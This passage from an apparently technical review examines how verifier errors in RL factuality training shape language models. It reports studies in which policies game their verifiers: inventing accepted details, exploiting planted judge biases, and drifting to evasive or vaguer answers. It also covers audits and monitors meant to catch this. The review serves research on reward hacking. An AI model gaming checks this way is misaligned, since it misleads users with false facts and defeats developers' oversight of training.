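In the full grid, the setting with more false negatives scored higher in six of the ten such pairs, lower in three and the same in one. However, the design cannot test whether precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, should be preferred over recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted. For each group, the researchers made one random decision about whether to turn every pass into a failure, and another about whether to turn every failure into a pass. If neither change happens, the advantages stay the same, and if both happen, they are reversed. If only one happens, every response has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. With rates of 5% and 50%, these outcomes have probabilities of 47.5%, 2.5% and 50%, whichever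 rate is the FPR.

The two columns therefore compare nearly identical training conditions, and their differences of up to 2.6 points mostly reflect variation between runs. Plesner and colleagues warn that the grid does not show whether precision or recall matters more in general. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to prioritise precision, but its current text does not support that reading.

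The grid also seems to contradict the prediction for a J of zero. When both rates were 50%, the best reward was still 0.781, up from 0.487 before training. The researchers had left the reward's penalty for responses without a code block uncorrupted, so the model could still learn to finish its answers in the right format, which it often failed to do early in training.

The same study then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the verifier, the best validation reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter one, the reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each verifier was used in only one run and judged a different policy's outputs,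 so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the difference in reward. The smaller verifier's run does show that a real verifier can do more harm than a very high rate of random errors, since the best reward was 0.817 even with 40% of groups flipped at random.

### What carries over to fact-checkers

In factuality training too, more data or more training can make up for random errors if J is positive. Averaging over many claims also helps. Suppose each response in a GRPO group has 25 claims, of which about 20 are true, with a standard deviation of two in the number of true claims. With the invented verifier's random errors, each additional true claim raises a response's advantage 58% as much as it would with perfect verdicts. If the standard deviation is four, the figure is 82%, because real differences between the responses then outweigh the noise.

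Labels from a verifier do not all have the same chance of being wrong. Even when its errors on individual claims are independent, they reverse close pairs far more often than clear ones. This is fairly harmless, since every flip rate is below one half and a mistake on a close pair does little harm. Topics where the verifier is usually wrong are more dangerous. Suppose a tenth of the pairs concern such a topic and have a flip rate of 60%, while the rest have a rate of 2.2%. The overall rate is still 8%, but on that topic the optimal gap is −4 instead of the 24 that a uniform 8% rate would give, so DPO teaches the policy to prefer the less factual response. More data from the same verifier would reinforce the mistake. The same can happen with a writing style that raises the verifier's false positive rate.

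A fact-checker also repeats its errors, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up, so the mistakes averaged out over the epochs. Few verdicts changed when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their run, so a verifier that relies on an outdated page will probably accept the same false claim every time the policy makes it. If the verifier's errors also match the policy's own mistakes, the usual corrections may not help. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true noise rates.

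The preference studies measured which answer a judge liked better, and the code studies ran unit tests. None of them counted false claims in long responses. Their results are best treated as an estimate of the harm a given error rate would do if the errors were scattered. At the invented verifier's 8% flip rate, the developer would need about 40% more preference pairs to compensate. To check whether the estimate applies, the developer needs flip rates for separate topics and styles, because an overall rate of 8% could reflect harmless noise or errors concentrated in one topic, which the model would then learn backwards.

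## When the verifier accepts false claims

The verifier accepted Ilse Marten's false birth year, 1902, because it found a page about someone else with the same name. Suppose the policy also writes an otherwise identical biography without the birth year. Gold labels would favour this shorter version, because four of its five claims are true (80%), compared with four of six (67%) in the original. But the verifier accepts three of the five claims in the shorter version (0.60) and four of the six in the original (0.67). The original therefore becomes the chosen response, and training rewards the policy for including the false birth year.

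Whether guessing pays depends on how often the verifier accepts the guesses. When the score is the share of accepted claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance is higher than the response's current score. Low-scoring responses, which are often about obscure people, are therefore the easiest to improve by inventing details. Other rewards set a fixed threshold. If an accepted claim earns 2 points and a rejected one loses 3, a claim pays when its chance of acceptance is above 60%. The table shows how likely a claim has to be true before stating it pays, for several false positive rates and the invented verifier's FNR of 0.15:

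| FPR on the topic | Claim pays if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 62% |
| 0.40 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 29% |
| 0.60 | 0% |

An FPR of 0.20 hardly changes the threshold, which would be 60% with a perfect verifier. But on a topic where the FPR is above 0.60, even a claim that is certainly false earns points on average. Training would teach the policy to invent details on that topic, even if the verifier's overall FPR is 0.20.

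### Conservative reward models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of this mechanism in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They used the reward above, which adds 2 points for a true fact and subtracts 3 for a false one. FActScore was too slow to check every response during online training, so they trained reward models to predict its verdicts without looking anything up.

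Such a reward model's ratings on unfamiliar subjects are guesses determined by its training data. In experiments with quiz questions, reward models trained on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they were. Models trained on data in which every unfamiliar answer was wrong tended to rate unfamiliar answers as wrong.

For longer texts, the researchers trained a "standard" and a "conservative" reward model, each on 10,000 labelled examples per task. The standard model learned from GPT-3.5 responses, which can include facts that a smaller model cannot recognise, so it could learn to give unfamiliar content a high reward. The conservative model learned from responses by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama 2 makes more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so unfamiliar content mostly came with low rewards. When both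 scored new responses about unfamiliar subjects, the standard model greatly overestimated the reward and the conservative one did not.

Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and to summarise the plots of books and films. They started with supervised training on Wikipedia sentences and continued with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that, unlike GRPO, uses a second network to predict how good a response should be. Only the reward model differed between the two PPO runs. FActScore gave these shares of true facts:

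| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| PPO, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two PPO models stated about the same number of true facts, so the difference came mainly from false ones. On unfamiliar subjects, the policy trained with the conservative reward model gave vaguer answers instead of inventing details.

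Conservatism may not have caused the whole improvement, because the reward models were also trained on responses from different generators. The conservative one had seen responses much like those it would score during PPO, so it may have been better at telling the policy's true claims from its false ones. A cleaner test would train both reward models on the same responses and change only how they score unfamiliar claims. FActScore also supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any false claims it accepts would count as true in both training and evaluation.

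No one appears to have directly replicated this method. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five other factuality methods but not this one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, training a truthfulness reward model on verified claims from the base model's own responses. It reports better factuality than the base model, Qwen2.5-14B, with two versions of the reward, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of conservatism either.

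A developer can also make scoring more conservative by increasing the penalty for rejected claims. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected one loses *c* points, stating a claim raises the expected score only when its chance of acceptance is above *c*/(1 + *c*). To discourage invention on a topic with an FPR of 0.80, *c* has to be above 4, which means that claims on every topic need more than an 80% chance of acceptance. On a topic where missing documents lead the verifier to reject 30% of true claims, a true claim has only a 70% chance, so the policy would learn to leave out facts it could have stated correctly.

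### Random and exploitable false positives

Two verifiers with the same error rates can push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose we ask the policy when Marten was born. It gives the correct year, 1904, in 30% of its answers, 1902 in 42%, and other wrong years in 28%. Both verifiers always accept 1904 and accept 60% of the wrong answers, so J is 0.40 for both.

The first verifier randomly accepts 60% of wrong answers, whichever year they give. Each wrong year then earns 0.6 on average and 1904 earns 1, so training favours the correct answer. The second verifier always accepts 1902, because of the namesake's page, and always rejects the other wrong years, so 1902 and 1904 earn the same reward. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each year, 1902 becomes more likely relative to 1904, because the policy produces it more often and so reinforces it more. The other wrong years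 gradually disappear, leaving 1902 as the only wrong answer. Since the verifier always accepts it, the FPR is then 1 and J is 0. An audit before training would have found a J of 0.40 for both verifiers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition for this kind of growth. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check.) They assume that the verifier has no false negatives and that training follows the exact gradient. Let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let *s_H*, *s_G* and *s_N* be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. Then *q* grows exactly when:

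$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The term with *q* is never negative, and it grows as accepted errors become more common, so these errors can reinforce themselves. The other term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. In the birth-year example, the term with *q* is 2*q* and the other term is −1, so accepted errors become more common relative to correct answers once they make up more than half of the accepted answers. The share for 1902 is 58%, which is above that threshold.

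In a real language model, responses share parameters and the tipping point can be at a different value. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when *q* started at 0.1, rose and then fell when *q* started at 0.3, and fell throughout when *q* started at 0.5.

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if it depends on a feature of the response that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. For example, a policy writing a biography can choose which details to include and how precise to make them, but not whose biography to write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by treating a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and random noise. Reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without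 doing the task better, occurs when training increases the average bias. Gupta and Joshi report that this study planted eight biases in a judge and that policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps.

### What happens when the policy finds a weakness

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* planted exploitable errors in an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. With one of these errors, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% with two other errors, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time its triggering feature was present.

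The outcome depended on how common the feature was before training and on whether responses containing it tended to be more accurate than average:

| Feature before training | Responses with it are more accurate | Responses with it are less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy reaches a plateau | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The feature spreads and accuracy reaches a plateau | The feature fades, with little effect |

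The verifier's initial false positive rate predicted results poorly. When the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, limiting these to one side of the correct answer lowered the initial rate but led to worse results. In biographies, exact dates may usually be right for famous people and wrong for obscure ones. A verifier that accepts dates too easily could then cause a plateau for famous people and a decline for obscure ones.

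Some real verifier errors do no visible damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-training study in which incomplete tests accepted wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but the false positives did not increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests did not change.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task closer to the problem of invented details. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and the model must explain the decision by citing the features that mattered. The researchers could compute the right answer exactly. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise the model for adding irrelevant features.

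After 150 training steps, this verifier gave the 4-billion-parameter policy an average score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. In one late explanation, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a length limit would probably not have caught the problem.

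Before training, the researchers had also tested each verifier on explanations with known faults, measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high on average. The flawed verifier preferred the worse one 21% of the time. Randomly flipping 30% of the citations raised that figure to 31%, but random noise in training only weakened learning. The direction of the error therefore matters as well as its frequency. Verifiers that scored too generously did harm in all ten replication runs. The harm was clear in seven of them, and its size varied.

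A developer could adapt this test by writing pairs of biographies that differ only in one invented detail and counting how often the verifier ranks the version with the invention higher. A high count on some topic would suggest that the verifier is unreliable there, but a low count would be weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the policy's inventions may be more plausible than the developer's.

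### How wrong credit grew in medical training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked wrong acceptances step by step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts. Each prompt came with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A judge model decided which criteria the answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three frontier models from different companies provided the reference verdicts.

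When grading the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%, measured against the panel's majority. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive and false negative rates are higher.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, which probably misses some errors. The table gives the wrong share of new credit, weighted by the importance of each criterion, for the medical run and a parallel one on science questions:

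| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the total amount of undeserved credit was growing, and the rise in its share of new credit was not due only to slowing real improvement. Results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, support this. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrong credit under GPT-4o-mini.

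The judges made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, inferred content that the answer never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. This mix barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have caused more of the errors the judges were already making. Fact-checkers can also accept a related topic in place of the claim, as the one Pavlíček and colleagues tested did when it searched all of Wikipedia.

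The study is limited evidence about false claims because most of its criteria test whether an answer includes certain content, so wrongly given credit often reflects an omission rather than a false statement. Each setting also had only one training run, and the panel consisted of language models that may make the same mistakes as the judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another medical study, found a similar change with different judges. Of the physician-written criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed about a quarter before training and nearly half afterward.

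The most effective remedy Mahmoud and colleagues tested was a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but it costs substantially more to run, and about a sixth to a fifth of new medical credit was still wrong. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead adds explicit checks that the required information or action appears in the answer, and adapts the rubrics during training. This gave better results than fixed rubrics on medical tasks with text and images. A fact-checker could apply the same idea by accepting a claim only if the judge can point to a passage that states it.

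### Fixed pairs, repeated rounds and online training

The training method determines how many chances the policy has to learn to exploit a weakness in the verifier. Suppose 1% of responses contain a feature that causes the verifier to accept false claims, and the odds of the feature double each time the developer samples responses, scores them and trains the policy. The share of responses containing it rises to 2% after one round, 24% after five and 91% after ten.

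DPO on fixed pairs is a single round of training. It can teach any error that already appears in the sampled responses, including the habit of stating birth years, but it cannot reward a more extreme version that appears later because the verifier never scores the trained policy's responses. Repeated DPO scores new responses in each round, so it can reward more extreme versions, but the developer can audit the verifier between rounds. Online training scores new responses at every step, often for hundreds of steps, so even a rare feature can become common.

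This order follows from the mechanism, but there is little direct evidence of it for factuality. Earlier work used automatic evaluation methods such as FActScore to build DPO pairs, but Chen and colleagues found that using such a method directly as the online reward led to reward hacking. The model gave short or irrelevant answers, which even a verifier with perfect verdicts would reward. Chen and colleagues also cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per response to less than five seconds, so online training can now use a verifier that searches for evidence. Kang and colleagues had to rely on a reward model instead.

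Amatya and colleagues found that offline and online methods performed about equally well, and that neither group was clearly better than the untrained model. They used smaller training budgets than the original papers did. They ran one online method in its original setup for 400 steps, a tenth of the published number. Policies took up to 478 steps to exploit the planted biases, so short runs like this are weak evidence that online training is safe.

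Starting with cautious offline training may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at several values of β, the setting that keeps the policy close to its reference model, and then trained it online against learned reward models. The higher β was during DPO, the more reward hacking the policy later showed on school mathematics problems. The caution here was in the policy rather than the verifier, so the result does not contradict Kang and colleagues. It does suggest that a high β in DPO cannot replace a reward that penalises invention.

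### Retraining the verifier and checking it against gold labels

If an audit finds claims that the verifier wrongly accepts, the developer can use them to retrain it. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this approach in which researchers searched for inputs that fooled a judge of mathematics answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two data sets. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and the test covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

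The examples used to retrain a fact-checker should come from the current policy's claims. They should include true claims that the fact-checker wrongly rejected, because otherwise it may learn to reject too much. The developer then needs to audit the fact-checker again on new claims, because the policy may exploit other weaknesses.

Finding false claims that the verifier has accepted requires information from outside the training run. Moya and colleagues proved that the record of prompts, responses and verdicts can be identical whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot be guaranteed to detect the errors, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not help.

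They then tested a correction based on audits. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only part of each answer. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. For the corrected version, they audited some or all of the accepted answers to see whether they were correct, and each update lowered the probability of the errors found. They also adjusted the correction so it would not slow the overall rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

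Audits cost almost nothing in that task, but auditing factual claims is expensive. If a run produces 8,000 accepted biographies of 25 claims each, auditing a quarter of them would cost $375,000 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid. Less frequent checks may not be enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept the feature that fooled the flawed verifier and combined it with correct reasoning.

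Using periodic checks only to decide when to stop training takes fewer resources. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. A constant bias in either judge would shift its scores by the same amount throughout training, so an increase in this share suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

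Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with access to the rubric, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Moya and colleagues' result means that no such signal can be reliable in every case, so it is best used to decide when to collect gold labels.

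Checking one accepted claim from each of 300 responses would cost $2,250. If 30 of those claims were false, the 95% interval for the share of accepted claims that are false would be about 7% to 14%, which is precise enough to notice a large increase between checkpoints. Because this share normally falls as a policy becomes more accurate, even an unchanged share could mean that the policy is learning to get false claims accepted.

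## When the verifier rejects true claims, or saying less is rewarded

The verifier rejected the true claim that Ilse Marten published a catalogue of Javanese mosses in 1938, because its search found no mention of the catalogue. Suppose the policy also writes the same biography without that claim. Under gold labels, the original would score higher, with four of six claims true (67%) compared with three of five (60%) in the shorter version. But the verifier accepts the same four claims in both, so the shorter version scores 0.80 and the original 0.67. The shorter version becomes the chosen response, and training rewards the policy for leaving out a true fact.

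The policy can also avoid such rejections by being vague. More documents support "She wrote about plants" than a claim that gives a catalogue's subject and year, and "Little is known about her work" gives the verifier almost nothing to check. Both vague statements reduce false negatives but make the biography less informative, so a falling FNR during training isn't necessarily an improvement.

How far this goes depends on the reward. With the reward used earlier, 2 points for an accepted claim and −3 for a rejected one, a claim pays only if its chance of acceptance is above 60%. The table keeps the FPR at 0.20 and varies the FNR:

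| FNR on the topic | Claim pays if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.35 | 89% |
| 0.45 | Never |

Once the FNR on a topic exceeds 0.40, even true claims about it lose points on average. Training then teaches the policy to say nothing specific on that topic, even when it could answer correctly.

### Rare subjects and missing documents

An FNR above 40% is plausible for obscure subjects. In the *LLMPEDIA* audit, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted 43% of the claims about the subjects furthest from the starting point. If all of these were true, a verifier that rejected them would have an FNR of about 43% on those subjects. If only half were true, the FNR would be about 28%. These figures cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, and about half of the most distant subjects had none.

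*LLMPEDIA* did not train a policy on these verdicts. The closest training experiment is in *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CorVer, counts how often a sentence's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence earns 0.1 if the count is at least 20 and loses 0.2 if it is zero. The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% of those earning 0.1 were correct, but so were 24% of those losing 0.2, the heaviest penalty. A sentence with no usable subject and object earns 0, so by this reward alone a vague remark scores higher than a true claim with a count of zero.

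Even so, the trained models got better at answering questions about rare subjects. On PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying fame, the average gain across six models was 7.0 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12.3 for the most popular. But CorVer also rewards a correct final answer and counts a refusal as wrong, so the policy could not gain by refusing to answer. Without that reward, Llama-3.2-3B's PopQA accuracy was 21.1% instead of 26.3%, still above the untrained model's 18.5%. A biography has no required final answer, so the policy can omit a rare fact without losing such a reward.

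False negatives can also prevent a policy from learning to use what it knows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions without documents, using one of two rewards. One required an exact match with the reference answer, so it rejected correct answers that were worded differently. The other came from a language model judge that compared meanings. Llama's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.1% with exact matching and to 46.4% with the judge, and OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. The paper attributes the difference to how rarely exact matching gives a reward.

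A policy may avoid false negatives if it can change whatever triggers them. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. A policy writing about Marten's catalogue cannot avoid them this way, because the trigger is a missing document about the fact itself. If the verifier rejects everything about a subject, all responses about it earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

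None of these experiments trained the same policy with good and poor document coverage and then counted the true facts it stopped stating. The evidence that false negatives make a policy drop rare facts is therefore mostly indirect, based on how the reward is calculated and on the large share of claims that searches can neither confirm nor refute.

### Two rules for missing evidence

A verifier needs a rule for claims on which its search finds nothing decisive. VeriScore rejects a claim unless the evidence supports it. The opposite rule accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it. A retrieval miss then has these effects:

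| The claim is | Reject unless supported | Accept unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| True | False negative | Correct verdict |
| False | Correct verdict | False positive |

For a random sample of subjects with Wikipedia articles, *LLMPEDIA* found 68.4% of claims supported, 30.5% unsettled and 1.2% contradicted. A rule that rejects both unsettled and contradicted claims would reject about 317 claims in 1,000, while a rule that rejects only contradicted claims would reject 12. If 80% of the unsettled claims were true and the other verdicts were all correct, the first rule would reject 244 true claims and the second would accept 61 false ones.

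The second rule makes a quarter as many mistakes as the first but gives a much weaker training signal. Only 73 of the 1,000 claims are false, and the second rule accepts 61 of them, so its FPR is 84% and its J is 0.16. The first rule rejects 244 of the 928 true claims, so its FNR is 26% and its J is 0.74. The policy could invent details about undocumented subjects with little risk under the second rule, but it would learn to avoid those subjects under the first.

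A developer could instead leave unsettled claims out of the score. Training would then not penalize true facts that the search cannot find, but it would also do little to discourage invented ones. In this sample, 98% of the remaining claims are supported, so many responses would get nearly the same score and training would have few differences to learn from.

### Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward

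In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives a whole response 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved passages and 0 if it finds any. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the response alongside eight passages without splitting it into claims. Under its instructions, leaving information out is not an error, and a response may contain information missing from the passages.

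Scoring the whole response partly makes up for the rule's weakness. In the *LLMPEDIA* example, the evidence contradicts only about 16% of false claims. If a response contains ten false claims and the verifier catches each one independently, it finds at least one contradiction 83% of the time, compared with 16% for a response with a single false claim. The reward is therefore much better at discouraging responses full of guesses than at removing an isolated fabrication.

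The researchers took training prompts from real conversations with chatbots and saved up to ten web pages for each. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages, because so few are often not enough to check a response. This excluded many of the subjects on which the rule would accept the most invented claims, so the experiment is weak evidence about training on obscure subjects.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared it with models trained by other methods. The hallucination rate for long responses is the share of claims the evaluator could not support, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and other subjects. For short questions, it is the share answered wrongly. AlpacaEval gives the model general instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its answers, adjusting for length.

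| Training | Hallucination, long responses | Hallucination, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO with VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR's clearest advantage over VeriScore is that the model's general answers stayed about as good as before. On long responses, its hallucination rate was only 3.1 points lower, and almost all of that gap came from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%), with little difference on WildHallucinations (29.2% against 29.5%). The VeriScore run also stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, because general performance was deteriorating. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a larger lead on long responses (37.7% against 46.9%).

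The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore seems to have removed mostly unsupported claims. But the evaluator counted a claim as correct only if ten 100-word passages about the person supported it, so some of the about 16 unsupported claims dropped per biography could have been true. If a tenth were, the model lost 1.6 true claims per biography that the count of correct claims would not show.

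### Why the policy learned to abstain

For short questions, Binary RAR gives "I don't know" a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. A policy with a 90% chance of answering correctly has an expected reward of 0.9 if it answers and 1 if it abstains, so the reward alone always favours abstaining. The penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents the policy from abstaining on everything.

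The formula behind DPO shows how this can produce sensible abstention. If β now denotes the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same, while wrong answers almost disappear. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% and abstains 2%. With a perfect verifier, the best policy answers correctly 97% of the time and abstains 3%. If the reference model's shares were 5%, 90% and 5%, the best policy would abstain half the time.

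The results fit this pattern. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27, while correct ones fell only from about 20 to 18. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When it had to answer every question, its PopQA accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had made it guess less without reducing its factual knowledge.

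False negatives upset this balance because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer but never an abstention. In the idealised formula, a false negative rate *f* multiplies the odds of answering correctly instead of abstaining by exp(−*f*/β). Even an *f* of 0.01 would cut those odds by a factor of 28 when β is 0.003, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.001. Real training stops far short of this optimum, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but they show why a weak penalty is risky.

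Training similarly discourages long responses. If the verifier wrongly sees a contradiction in 2% of true claims, a response with 30 true claims earns the reward 55% of the time, and one with ten earns it 82% of the time. Adding a claim can never raise the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues found in one comparison that a penalty of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and that 0.003 prevented this. Their main Qwen3-8B run still used 0.001, with a rule to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

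### Reward variants that failed

The researchers also varied the treatment of missing evidence and the way the reward combines verdicts:

| Reward | When evidence is missing | Score | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Reject | Share of claims accepted | General, superficial statements |
| Binary VeriScore | Reject | 1 or 0, with a cutoff at half the claims | Less useful answers, because the score was still sensitive to style |
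| Conflict-only VeriScore | Accept | Share of claims accepted | True but less relevant statements |
| Rating-based RAR | Accept | 0 to 10 for the whole response | Styles that the verifier rated highly |
| Binary RAR | Accept | 1 or 0 for the whole response | Similar general quality |

Conflict-only VeriScore is the most informative failure. It does not penalize undocumented claims, so a retrieval miss no longer trains the policy to drop a true fact. The policy still drifted towards less relevant statements, because adding safe claims raises the share that the verifier accepts. Under Binary RAR, extra safe claims do not increase the reward. Changing the rule for missing evidence was therefore not enough to keep the answers useful, and neither was using a binary score.

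### Less useful answers without wrong verdicts

A policy can become brief or evasive even if every verdict is correct. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose model answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law, tested how much of this comes from the objective. Their full reward has three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,W$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. Adding 1 to *T* also slightly favours longer answers. An answer with three claims, all supported, gets 0.75 from the first term, and one with 19 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.90, whereas plain precision would rank the shorter answer higher.

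The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
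| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. A perfect verifier would have accepted those statements too. Only when the reward included the relevance term did the model state more supported facts and still win more than half the comparisons.

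A larger λ also makes riskier claims worth stating. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, another claim is worth adding under the first term alone if its chance of acceptance is above 77%. With λ at 0.1, that threshold falls to 68%. This may explain why the last model in the table had more unsupported claims than the other trained models, although some of the increase reflects longer answers.

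Length matching did not solve the problem for DPO. The same researchers trained only on pairs in which the chosen response's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. The resulting model had a precision of 67.8% and 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the original model's 23.5, but its win rate was only 37.8%. On FACTORY-Hard, a set of especially hard prompts, the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 16.4, but the win rate was 30.1%. Matching lengths removed the shortcut of writing shorter answers, but pairs ranked only by precision still could not teach the model to stay on the subject.

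Length-matched DPO sometimes does less damage. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a similar limit on length, and in their comparison DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by only 1.7 points. It also reduced hallucination much less than online training did, so the policy may have changed less.

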